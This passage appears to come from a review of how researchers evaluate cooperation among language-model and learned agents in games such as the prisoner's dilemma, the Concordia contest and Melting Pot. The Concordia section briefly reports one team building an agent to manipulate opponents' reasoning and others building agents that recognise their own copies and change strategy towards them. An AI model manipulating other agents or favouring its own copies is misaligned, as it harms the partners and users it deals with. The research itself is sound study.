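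The simulation also offered only three attitudes, and without mutation, an attitude that died out couldn't return. An earlier study by Suzuki and Arita (2024), which Pal and colleagues summarise, included mutation. It gave agents running on Llama 2 short personality descriptions, which another language model occasionally rewrote to sound more or less cooperative. The population often got stuck in defection, but cooperative descriptions kept re-emerging. Such a recovery can't appear in a simulation that stops once everyone is aggressive.

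A particularly good strategy also couldn't spread in Willis and colleagues' simulation, because each player drew a new one for every match. They chose this design to study the typical behaviour that a prompt produces, though they also found that performance varied considerably within each attitude. Users who could see which strategies earned the most would copy them, but we can learn little from these results about the best aggressive or cooperative strategy a model can write.

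Finally, the results depend on the opponents. Willis and colleagues entered the three attitudes into a tournament with 11 standard strategies written by people, including tit-for-tat and random play, and repeated it 200 times. The cooperative and neutral attitudes did well and the aggressive one did badly. They caution that aggressive strategies might do better against other opponents. A tournament with more unconditional cooperators, for example, would give aggressive strategies more players to exploit.

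Both models are now well behind current ones. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have since examined much larger groups with the same concern that competition could push deployed AI assistants towards aggression.

### Strategies inferred from single replies

Pal and colleagues reconstructed the models' strategies from individual moves instead of asking the models to write strategies. They described the outcome of one previous round and asked for the next move, 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes. They also asked 50 times for an opening move. The prompt called the two moves L and R and said only that the game would last "several rounds". The table shows how often each model cooperated.

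| Model | Opening | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After both defected | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | Forgiver |
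| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit-for-tat |

*Forgiver* is tit-for-tat with one change: it cooperates after both players have defected. It still retaliates whenever the other player defects alone. If one of two Forgivers defects by accident, they take turns defecting, just as two tit-for-tat players would. A second accident by either player gets them cooperating again, whereas two tit-for-tat players may end up defecting together. At 1 per cent noise, two Forgivers cooperate in about 75 per cent of moves in the long run, compared with 50 per cent for tit-for-tat.

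Pal and colleagues then calculated how the inferred strategies would do against each other in matches averaging 100 rounds. They ran a separate tournament for each of 15 versions of the experiment, which differed in the payoffs, the stated chance of the game ending and one line of the prompt. Claude's strategy won 12 of the 15 tournaments when self-play counted and 11 when it didn't. They conclude that Forgiver is the successful strategy among language models.

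The margins could be tiny, however. In the tournament based on the table above, five matches of full cooperation would have earned 15 points (3 per match, since scores are averages per round). GPT-5 came first with 14.9793 and Claude second with 14.9792. Apart from Gemini, the models all earned exactly 3 points against each other and against their own copies, so the order of those four depended entirely on how their strategies responded to Gemini's occasional opening defection. GPT-4o scored lowest of the four because its strategy, grim trigger, defects in every round after an opponent's first defection.

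Self-play mattered much more when the prompt told the models to get more points than the other agent. Four models then defected almost all the time, while Llama played almost exactly like grim trigger. Llama came first with 6.88 points, and the others scored about 5.12 each, but 3 of Llama's points came from playing itself. Without self-play, Llama would have come last with 3.88 points, and the others would have scored about 4.12 each.

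### How well do the inferred strategies predict live play?

When the same five models played live without a known last round, they all cooperated throughout. As Pal and colleagues say, this is consistent with the inferred strategies, but it was an easy test. Since no model defected, the matches involved only the first two columns of the table. The result would have been the same if all five models had played tit-for-tat or always-cooperate.

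The only prediction that could easily have failed was Gemini's opening move. Gemini made six opening moves in these matches, four against other models and two in self-play. If it had an 82 per cent chance of cooperating each time, it would cooperate in all six about 30 per cent of the time, so the live matches neither confirm nor contradict the 82 per cent figure.

The predictions did miss GPT-5's last-round defections in matches of known length. A strategy made up of an opening move and four replies can't include this behaviour, because it doesn't keep track of the round number. Although the models could answer freely, the form of the questions limited the strategies Pal and colleagues could find, much as a fixed list of strategies would have.

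A follow-up experiment by Pal and colleagues suggests that the other replies in the table may not reliably predict live play. They repeated the questions but described the last two rounds instead of one. Claude had always cooperated when told only that it had exploited the other player in the last round, but it never did in 50 attempts when also told that both players had cooperated in the round before. This situation arises when one of two cooperators defects by accident.

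The next table shows what would happen if two copies of Claude followed each set of replies and the first copy defected by accident in round 3 (in bold).

| Claude's replies based on | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| One past round | C C **D** C D C D C D C | C C C D C D C D C D |
| Two past rounds | C C **D** D C D D D C D | C C C D D D C D D D |

With the one-round replies, the copies take turns defecting and cooperate in half of their moves after the accident. With the two-round replies, they defect together every other round and cooperate in only a quarter of their moves. Both sets of replies give 100 per cent cooperation if neither copy defects by accident. An evaluator could test which set describes Claude better, if either does, by deliberately flipping one move in a live match. The model sees the whole history in live play, so it might behave differently from both.

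Small edits to the prompt could also change the inferred strategy. Llama's replies resembled generous tit-for-tat until Pal and colleagues added a line saying that each round had a 1 per cent chance of being the last. Llama then switched to grim trigger, never cooperating again after any defection. In error-free self-play, its cooperation rate would be 100 per cent with either prompt.

Pal's experiments and Willis's both included GPT-4o, so its results allow a rough comparison of the methods. It looked fully or almost fully cooperative towards cooperative partners whether it wrote a neutral strategy, answered questions about single rounds or played live. Its results against defectors differed between methods. The neutral strategies it wrote cooperated in 42 per cent of rounds against aggressive strategies, which typically opened with a defection. A player that gave the replies Pal and colleagues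 recorded would cooperate in almost none, because it would never return to cooperation after that first defection.

This difference of about 40 points can't be attributed to writing a strategy in advance, because the prompts differed too. In Willis's study, models were asked for a strategy for a well-known game, while in Pal's they were given a description of an unnamed interaction and had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. Neither study ran a clean comparison, which would give one model the same description and opponents, and have it write a strategy in some matches and play live in others. Some of the opponents would have to defect first, since the two methods give the same result when everyone cooperates.

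### Following an assigned strategy

At the far end of the scale, the evaluator chooses the strategy and the agent only carries it out. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, did this with eight agents running on Llama 3 70B. The agents played the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each member orders either a budget meal or a more expensive premium one. Ordering the budget meal counts as cooperation. Each agent's prompt contained one of four strategies:

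| Strategy | Orders | Punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-going cooperator | Always budget | Nobody |
| Cooperator-punisher | Always budget | Agents who order premium |
| Moralist | Always budget | Agents who order premium, and agents who fail to punish |
| Reluctant cooperator | Premium until punished, then always budget | Nobody |

The agents' orders matched their assigned strategies 100 per cent of the time. Giving the agents invented lifestyles, such as that of a morning runner who needs nutritious food, made no difference. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues spent considerable time adjusting the prompts to get accurate answers, so the 100 per cent partly reflects those adjustments.

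The result shows that the model could understand and follow a short strategy. It shows almost nothing about how cooperative the model is, because the same model ordered the budget meal in one role and the premium meal in another. The cooperation rate depends on which strategies the evaluator assigns. If all eight agents were easy-going cooperators, the rate would be 100 per cent, and if all eight were reluctant cooperators, it would be zero because nobody would ever punish anyone.

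The agents didn't decide when to change strategy either. After each meal, a formula gave the chance that an agent would copy the strategy of a randomly chosen role model:

chance of copying = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(own payoff − role model's payoff))

An agent would switch 73 per cent of the time if its role model had earned one point more, and half the time if the two had earned the same. In a group of eight, chance would have a large effect on the result.

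In two of the six simulations, the researchers let the model decide how much punishers and those they punished would lose. Reluctant cooperators came to dominate both times. When punishers lost 1 point and those they punished lost 3 or 6, reluctant cooperators disappeared, leaving either only moralists or a mix of moralists and cooperator-punishers. The researchers suggest that the model had set penalties too low to deter defection. This is the only result that might reflect the model's own tendencies, and it comes from two simulations of ten meals each. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

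The strategy list also made cooperation easier. It had no strategy that keeps defecting after punishment, so a single punishment made any defector cooperate from then on. Adding such a strategy can undo cooperation, as the previous sections explained. The share of reluctant cooperators is a poor guide to the cooperation rate, because they always cooperate once somebody has punished them.

Many evaluations partly assign the agent's strategy. All five models that Pal and colleagues tested switched to always defect, or nearly so, when told to exploit the other agent, and four switched to always cooperate when "Be a saint" was added to the prompt. Willis's aggressive and cooperative attitudes are also partly assigned, so the results for them mostly measure how well a model can write the kind of strategy it was asked for. That is useful to know if users will give such instructions. Only the neutral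 strategies reveal much about what a model does when it isn't asked to be cooperative or aggressive.

### Delegates, and programs that can read each other

People can also let a program make their decisions. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a game in which group members must together contribute enough to avoid a likely loss for everyone. The title's distinction between accuracy and precision matters for how evaluators report cooperation in such games. For example, if each group needs 120 points and one contributes 100 while another contributes 140, the average is exactly on target, but the first group fails. The average would make these delegates look fully successful, so an evaluator should also report how many groups reached the target.

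Committing to a program can change the game if the other player can see the program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has language models write programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, in which each program can read both its own source code and its opponent's. Between matches, the models can revise their programs after seeing what the opponent last submitted.

If programs can read each other's code, they can keep cooperating even when the last round is known. Suppose both players submit a program that always cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and always defects otherwise. Over ten rounds they earn 30 points each. If one player edits their program to defect in the last round, the code no longer matches, so the other program defects from the start and the edited one can earn at most 10 points. Without access to the code, the same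 edit to a tit-for-tat program would have gained 2 points.

The strategies on the usual lists respond only to past moves, so they can't take the other player's code into account. An evaluation limited to them could therefore understate how well agents would cooperate if they could inspect each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because it defects against a program that behaves identically but is written differently. It also works only if the code a player shows is the code that runs. A language model that chooses its moves during play can promise to cooperate in the last round, but the other player has no comparable way to check that it will.

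## Do results with a fixed pool of partners hold for partners outside it?

An evaluator can replace simple rules such as tit-for-tat with agents trained to play the game, or with language models. These partners behave in more varied ways, but the pool is still fixed, and a deployed agent may meet partners outside it.

### Two sets of learned behaviour

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating takes a single move, but elsewhere it usually takes a long series of actions. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied cooperation in two simple video games that their agents learned by trial and error. In these games, cooperation is a property of an agent's whole *policy*, its rule for choosing the next action from what it can see, rather than of a single action.

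In the game Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam. Hits earn no points, but a player hit twice leaves the game for a while, and the other can then collect all the apples. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often in versions where apples were scarce or hits removed a rival for longer.

Leibo and colleagues then reduced the game to a two-by-two payoff table. They formed a cooperative set of peaceful policies from versions with plentiful apples and short removals, and a defecting set of aggressive policies from versions with scarce apples and long removals. They drew policies from both sets, had them play each other, and recorded the rewards. Two cooperative policies give R, two defecting policies give P, and a mixed pair gives S and T. Researchers call a payoff table an *empirical game* when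 its options are whole policies and they fill it in by simulation.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey, and both score if both are near the prey when it is caught. The payoff tables for Wolfpack and Gathering both turned out to be prisoner's dilemmas, so they preserve the basic incentives of the two games.

The tables for Gathering and Wolfpack don't preserve how agents come to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues describe a factor that promotes cooperation in Gathering and discourages it in Wolfpack, but someone who knew only the two tables would have expected it to have a similar effect in both games.

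The reduction also leaves out policies that are neither clearly peaceful nor clearly aggressive. The paper's general definition uses two thresholds. In Gathering, policies that fire less often than the lower threshold are cooperative, those that fire more often than the upper one are defecting, and those in between are neither. Conditional policies are especially hard to classify because their label depends on which partner they had when the researchers counted their shots. For example, a policy that fires only after being hit looks peaceful with a peaceful partner and aggressive with a hostile one.

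Later work relaxes parts of this scheme. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) keeps policies with varying degrees of cooperation and builds a table from any two that differ in how cooperative they are. For games with many players, *SocialJax* (2025) gives the average reward of a cooperator and of a defector for each number of other players who cooperate. Suppose three players can each contribute 1 point to a pot that grows by half and is shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points when none, one or two of the others contribute, while a player who keeps the point ends up with 1, 1.5 or 2. This method shows how the temptation to defect depends on how many others cooperate, but it still divides policies into two kinds.

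Tables like these describe typical members of the sets that the researchers trained, but they don't predict how a policy trained with a different method would behave towards those members.

### Unfamiliar partners by design

Melting Pot is a set of tests designed to evaluate learning agents with unfamiliar partners. Its protocol separates the *substrate* (the game world and its rules) from the *background population* (the other individuals in it). Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like. The evaluator then puts the agents among background individuals they have never met, usually together with some familiar ones, with no chance to practise. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that this isolates how well agents generalise to new social situations, because they already know the physical world.

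The original version of Melting Pot had about 85 test scenarios. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), its designers could make so many because they trained the background individuals by reinforcement learning instead of programming each one by hand. They also expected to build new background populations from better agents as the technology improved. This would keep the tests difficult, but an agent's scores against old and new populations wouldn't be directly comparable.

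This design gives much better evidence about unseen partners than testing agents with the partners they trained with, because an agent that had only learned those partners' habits would probably do badly. But the background individuals come from the same general family of learning methods as many of the agents under test, so success with them is weaker evidence about partners such as people or language models.

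### A contest that rewards cooperation

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, applied a similar design to language models. They report on a 2024 contest that used Concordia, a text-based simulation in which agents talk and act in ordinary English. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around the model, and that code could handle things like memory and planning.

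The agents haggled over fruit, chose pubs with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played small games such as the prisoner's dilemma in a reality show. In *resident* scenarios, most players were copies of the agent under test and a minority followed a background strategy chosen by the organisers. These scenarios test whether the copies keep cooperating when outsiders are present. In *visitor* scenarios, the copies were the minority and most players followed the background strategy, which tests whether an agent can fit in with customs it didn't create.

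The organisers based their background strategies on intuition about common human behaviour, including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. These strategies give a reasonable variety of partners, but their mix isn't an estimate of how often deployed agents would meet each type.

The organisers also designed most scenarios so that an agent could reach its own goals only by finding arrangements that helped others too. An agent's score could then measure cooperation, and the organisers didn't have to decide how much one player's gain should count against another's loss.

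This design can't separate agents that like to cooperate from agents that cooperate only when it raises their own score. Both kinds cooperate throughout a long match of unknown length with a grim trigger partner and earn the same, but the second kind defects against a partner that always cooperates. The contest mostly offered situations like the grim trigger match, so a high score shows skill at finding mutual gains but is little evidence of restraint when exploiting a partner would earn more. The organisers included some uncooperative populations in the final evaluation, but the overall scores combine those results with the rest. One team described the contest as a zero-sum competition and built its agent to manipulate opponents' reasoning.

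On a scale from each scenario's worst possible score (0) to its best (1), the average agent scored 0.43. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These low scores may reflect a lack of ability more than a lack of goodwill, because Gemma, the small model behind the agents, sometimes failed to produce relevant output. The model is also now badly dated.

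Comparing the contest's stages gives better evidence about unseen partners. Several teams reported much higher scores in the public development scenarios than in the final evaluation, which had 14 hidden scenarios. Smith and colleagues say this may be a sign of overfitting.

The top five agents and the baseline then played against each other. The table shows their Elo ratings, a measure of relative performance also used in chess.

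| Agent | Rating in the hidden scenarios | Rating among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Super agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

MegaMind went from first place to last when the partners changed, but its original lead over Cgcal was only 24 points. On the usual Elo scale, that means a 53 per cent chance of doing better in a single comparison. Among the finalists, Cgcal led MegaMind by 128 points, which means a 68 per cent chance. Three other ranking methods also put Cgcal first in the final, but they placed MegaMind fourth, ahead of the baseline. The results are good evidence that the first stage couldn't identify the best agent for the second, but weaker evidence that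 MegaMind was especially bad with new partners.

Resident scenarios also gave teams a reason to treat copies differently from strangers. Two teams built agents that tried to recognise their own copies, and one of these agents switched strategy depending on whether it found any. The two teams finished 20th and 23rd in the hidden scenarios, so the approach didn't succeed here. If it had, high scores in resident scenarios would have been weak evidence of cooperation with other agents.

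### Four games and four changes to the rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested more capable models and varied the rules as well as the partners. Their pool had six members: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every model to maximise its own points.

The models played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the three-player public-goods game described above, and two less familiar games. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so a seller gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the proceeds. If the first invests, they earn 10 points each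 when the second shares, but the second takes all 20 by refusing. If the first doesn't invest, they earn 4 each when the second refuses to share, while the first earns 6 and the second 2 when the second shares.

When the models played each game only once, all except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public-goods game, where it cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. The whole pool cooperated in 10 per cent of moves in the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4o accounted for about 8 of those 10 points, so removing it from the pool would have removed most of the cooperation.

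Tewolde and colleagues then tried four *mechanisms*, which add something to the game without removing any of its original moves:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet for many rounds and see what happened in the last three.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners every round and see their partners' recent record. In an extended version, they also see the records of their partners' past partners.
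- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator move for them, and its rule can depend on who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments to each other that depend on their moves.

For mediation and contracts, the models themselves propose the terms and then vote on them.

The players' behaviour can be calculated from the paper's average payoffs, because in each game their combined payoff depends on only one quantity. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, the average payoff equals the lower of the two prices. The last column is the paper's combined score, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

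| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: contributions | Traveller's dilemma: lower price | Trust game: investments | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 2.19 | 9% | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 3.08 | 89% | 0.59 |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 2.12 | 67% | 0.32 |
| Reputation, extended | 36% | 10% | 2.07 | 43% | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 4.00 | 81% | 0.70 |
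| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 4.13 | 78% | 0.80 |

The trust game's score doesn't reflect whether the second player shares, because the two players earn 20 points between them whenever the first invests. A population in which every investor lost everything would therefore get a perfect score.

The combined score also hides large differences between games. Repetition worked well in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but produced contributions only a third of the time among three players. Contracts were the only mechanism that produced high cooperation in the public-goods game.

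### A new partner every round

The most direct evidence on whether cooperation extends to other partners is the drop from repetition, where the partner is fixed, to reputation, where partners change. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 77 per cent with a fixed partner to 41 per cent with changing ones, with the same models and payoffs. In the traveller's dilemma, the lower price was slightly lower with changing partners than with no mechanism.

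Tewolde and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with different lengths of visible history and different continuation probabilities. Cooperation ranged from 77 to 86 per cent with repetition and from 32 to 54 per cent with the two kinds of reputation, so the gap doesn't depend on one choice of settings. The finding that extra information about past partners makes results worse is less certain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the version with this information did worse in three of the five settings, once by less than a percentage point, and better in the other two.

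The paper proves that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every mechanism if the continuation probability is high enough, and the 80 per cent used in the main experiments meets that condition in these games. A lack of incentive therefore doesn't explain the drop. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict which one the models will reach.

With changing partners, the models cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no history. When a partner had just defected, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. These responses may explain what went wrong, because punishment can spread when partners change, whereas with a fixed partner it stays between two players. If Ann defects against Bob because Bob defected earlier, Ann's record contains a defection, and Carol may punish her for it.

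The drop shows that cooperation can depend on having a stable partner. But even in this experiment, all the partners came from the same six models, so the drop doesn't measure how the models would treat an unfamiliar partner.

### When users choose the model

The six models can also be the options in an empirical game, where two users each pick a model to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. A simplified version has two models, one that always defects and one that, like GPT-4o, cooperates half the time. The table shows the average points for the user who picks the model in each row.

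| | Other user picks the defecting model | Other user picks the half-cooperating model |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting model | 1 | 2 |
| Half-cooperating model | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The defecting model is the better choice whatever the other user picks. If five of the six models always defected and one cooperated half the time, the five would average 1.17 points each and the sixth would average 0.67. In the real single-round game, GPT-4o averaged 0.72 and the others between 1.06 and 1.28.

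Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to models that earn more. The simulation started with equal shares of all six models and ran for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the combined score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models disappeared. With a mechanism, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99 for repetition, 0.70 to 1.00 for mediation, and 0.80 to 1.00 for contracts.

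These simulations changed how often the models met each other, but not how any model behaved. How often they meet matters especially in groups of three. Suppose three of the six models can sustain cooperation among themselves, but not in a group that includes any of the other three. If all six models are equally common, only one group in eight consists entirely of cooperative models. Once the other three have died out, every group does. The repeated public-goods game fits this pattern. Contributions rose from 33 to 99 per cent, and in the final population Claude and both versions of Gemini would earn about 1.5 points per round, the payoff from full cooperation, while the other three models would earn between 1.24 and 1.31.

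A model's success can also depend on which rivals remain. In the public-goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points in the initial mix, more than each player earns when all three contribute and no payments are made. In the final population it would earn only 1.47. Claude averaged 0.85 in the initial mix, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude could be too nice under contracts while defectors remained.

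The simulation can also let a model with a small advantage take over the whole population. At each step it multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and then rescales the shares to add up to one. If the payoffs in this formula are in game points, a steady lead of 0.05 points multiplies a model's share relative to its rival's by about 150 over 1,000 steps. Each combination of models played only three times, so luck may decide which of two similar models wins. This matters less for the overall level of cooperation if both models are cooperative.

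There are no such results for reputation. A model's payoff under reputation depends on the whole mix of partners it meets, so the researchers couldn't build a sensible payoff table for the choice of model. Nobody therefore knows whether competition would help or hurt under reputation, the mechanism most relevant to changing partners.

### More models or more options

This evaluation restricts both the pool of models, to six, and the options that the rules give them. In a two-player game, the payoff table for choosing a model has 36 entries. A seventh model would add a row and a column without changing those entries. Adding a contract keeps the same rows and columns but can change every entry, because it gives the same models more options.

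For example, under a simple contract for the prisoner's dilemma, if only one player defects, the defector must give the cooperator 2 points. The table shows one player's payoff.

| Player's move | No contract, other cooperates | No contract, other defects | Contract, other cooperates | Contract, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating when there is no contract, and 1 point less when there is one. A purely selfish model would therefore switch from defection to cooperation once the contract was added, without any change in its character. The rise from 10 to 84 per cent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't evidence that the models became more cooperative, or that the single-round test had misjudged them, because the two tests gave the same models different options.

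A mediator might promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting independently earns only 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. Players therefore lose nothing by delegating, and they only need to trust the mediator, not each other.

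When games are repeated, the simulation's final population is stable only against the six models in the pool, not against every option open to a new partner. If the surviving model tolerated single defections, a newcomer could exploit it as Tester exploited tit-for-two-tats in Axelrod's second tournament. The simulation would reveal this weakness only if one of the six models already played like Tester. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

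A model already in the pool may also count as an outside partner if it is given a different prompt. Every model in the pool had the same instruction to maximise its own points, and Pal and colleagues found that adding a single sentence to the prompt could change a model's whole strategy.

Contracts allow a stronger prediction. Once an agreement like the one in the table is in force, any partner that understands it and tries to earn points will cooperate. This prediction is based on the payoffs, so it also applies to partners the evaluator hasn't tested.

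A contract helps only if it is well designed and the partner accepts it, because one refusal returns everyone to the original game. In the experiments, 81 per cent of the contracts proposed for the prisoner's dilemma, and 94 per cent of those for the public-goods game, ensured that a player could never do better by defecting. In the trust game, most models proposed such contracts only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. A less capable newcomer might also fail to delegate, even if delegating was in its interest.

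The added options must also be available where the agents are deployed. Contracts need someone to enforce the payments, and mediation needs a third party that every player trusts. If deployed agents have neither, a cooperation rate measured with contracts will probably overstate how often they cooperate. If they have enforceable contracts, the single-round figure of 10 per cent is likely to be far too low.

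## How can an evaluator check that a list of strategies is adequate?

A strategy list is adequate if adding the strategies it leaves out would not change the conclusion. Nobody can check this for every possible strategy, but several tests can expose a bad list. The easiest test reuses matches the evaluator has already run, provided that the records keep each opponent's results separate.

### Removing and adding one strategy at a time

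The simplest test is to recalculate the result with each strategy left out in turn, and then with a few new ones added. The table shows this test for an agent that plays tit-for-tat in ten-round matches without noise. The full panel consists of always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat.

| Change to the panel | Agent's cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Always defect removed | 100% |
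| Any one of the other three removed | 70% |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat added | 72% |
| An opponent that defects only in round 3 added | 80% |

The evaluator should report 77.5 per cent together with the range of 70 to 100. The range comes from the choice of opponents rather than from chance, so it isn't a confidence interval, and running more matches won't narrow it.

The same test can show whether a comparison between two agents depends on one opponent. Win-stay, lose-shift scores 10 points more than tit-for-tat on this panel, but if the evaluator removes always defect, both score 100 per cent.

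In a population model, the evaluator has to rerun the simulation after each change to the list, though the payoffs between the remaining strategies stay the same. Even strategies that always die out are worth removing as a test, because they can affect which other strategy wins, as tit-for-tat did in the calculations by Imhof and colleagues.

Changing the list one strategy at a time misses strategies that matter only in combination. Tit-for-two-tats and suspicious tit-for-tat can together displace tit-for-tat, but neither can do so alone, and convincers need followers to restart cooperation. The number of pairs to test grows quickly, and a list of 240 strategies has 28,680 of them. The test also can't reveal a strategy that the evaluator never thought of adding.

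### Copies of the same strategy

If the evaluator adds ten more copies of always defect to the four-opponent panel, the tit-for-tat agent cooperates in 41 of 140 moves. Its cooperation rate falls from 77.5 to about 29 per cent, although the panel contains no new behaviour.

Removing one opponent at a time doesn't reveal the problem. The rate only varies between 24 and 31 per cent, because at least ten of the eleven copies of always defect remain whichever opponent the evaluator removes. Removing all eleven brings the rate back to 100 per cent, so the evaluator should find the copies first and remove them as a group.

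Copies can be hard to spot because their names may differ. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat respond differently to an agent that defects first, but they behave identically towards one that never does. For the tit-for-tat agent, the original panel therefore contained the same cooperative opponent three times and one defector, and counting each once gives 55 per cent. An evaluator can look for opponents against which each tested agent makes the same moves, but a new agent may play differently against them.

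*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed *Nash averaging*, a method that automatically adjusts for copies of an agent. In the paper's example, agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 99 per cent of the time, so all three have the same average result. Adding a second copy of C gives B the highest average, because B beats both copies.

Nash averaging is based on a game in which two players each pick an agent, possibly at random, and want their pick to win. In equilibrium, each player picks A, B and C a third of the time each. With the extra copy, the two versions of C share C's third. The method then rates every agent by its expected result against this mix, so all of them get the same rating with or without the copy. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the picks most evenly.

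Another version compares agents across tasks. One player picks agents, and the other picks the tasks on which those agents do worst. When the scores are cooperation rates, this method can rate an agent as most cooperative because a defector can exploit it most often. In an example with four agents and the original panel as the tasks, the equilibrium puts all its weight on always defect. Against that opponent, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates 50 per cent of the time, tit-for-tat and grim trigger 10 per cent, and suspicious tit-for-tat 0 per cent, so win-stay, lose-shift ranks first. Extra copies of always defect no longer affect the result, but the other three opponents have no effect on it either.

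*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises Nash averaging on similar grounds. The method may evaluate agents on just a few tasks even when data on many are available, and evaluators cannot give important tasks more weight. Copies of a strategy sometimes reflect how common it is in deployment. If eleven of every fourteen partners in deployment always defect, then a panel of fourteen with eleven defectors is representative and the score of 29 per cent is correct.

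Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user and that its evaluations are harsh. Its weights can also be unstable. In another of their examples, a tiny change in the results moves half the weight from one agent to another.

Nash averaging also works only for *zero-sum* data, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The prisoner's dilemma isn't zero-sum, since both players can gain by cooperating. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to games with any payoffs and any number of players.

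Their method starts from a lottery over combinations of strategies, one strategy for each player. The lottery has to be a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, meaning that no player would gain by opting out in advance and committing to a single strategy. Each strategy's rating is

average payoff from opting out and playing it − average payoff from following the lottery

No rating is above zero, because otherwise a player would opt out of the lottery. Many lotteries meet this condition, so the method chooses one that makes the most tempting strategy as unattractive as possible. It fixes that strategy's rating, then repeats the procedure for the remaining strategies. Adding a copy of a strategy leaves the ratings unchanged, because the lottery already meets the condition that the copy adds.

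These ratings don't measure cooperation either. Suppose the only strategies are tit-for-tat and always defect, and matches average ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 10 each. The method chooses a lottery that assigns both players tit-for-tat with probability 1/17 and always defect otherwise. Following the lottery earns a player about 11.18 points on average. Ignoring it and playing either strategy earns about 10.24, so both strategies get the same rating, −0.94.

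This ranks a strategy that earns 30 points when paired with its own copy equally with one that earns 10. The lottery here produces mutual defection 16 times out of 17, although Marris and colleagues argue that their way of choosing it tends to favour high payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues, who used deviation ratings to rank their six models, sensibly reported average payoffs as well.

### Searching for a strategy that isn't on the list

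If an evaluation claims that a pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium, the evaluator should look for a strategy outside the list that would do better. For one player, the best-response gap is

largest payoff from any strategy the game allows − payoff from the player's present strategy

where the other players' strategies stay the same. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, call this quantity regret and take the largest value among the players. Others add the players' values together, so a report should specify which it uses. If no player can gain more than ε, the strategies form an *ε-equilibrium*, and a gap of zero means an exact Nash equilibrium.

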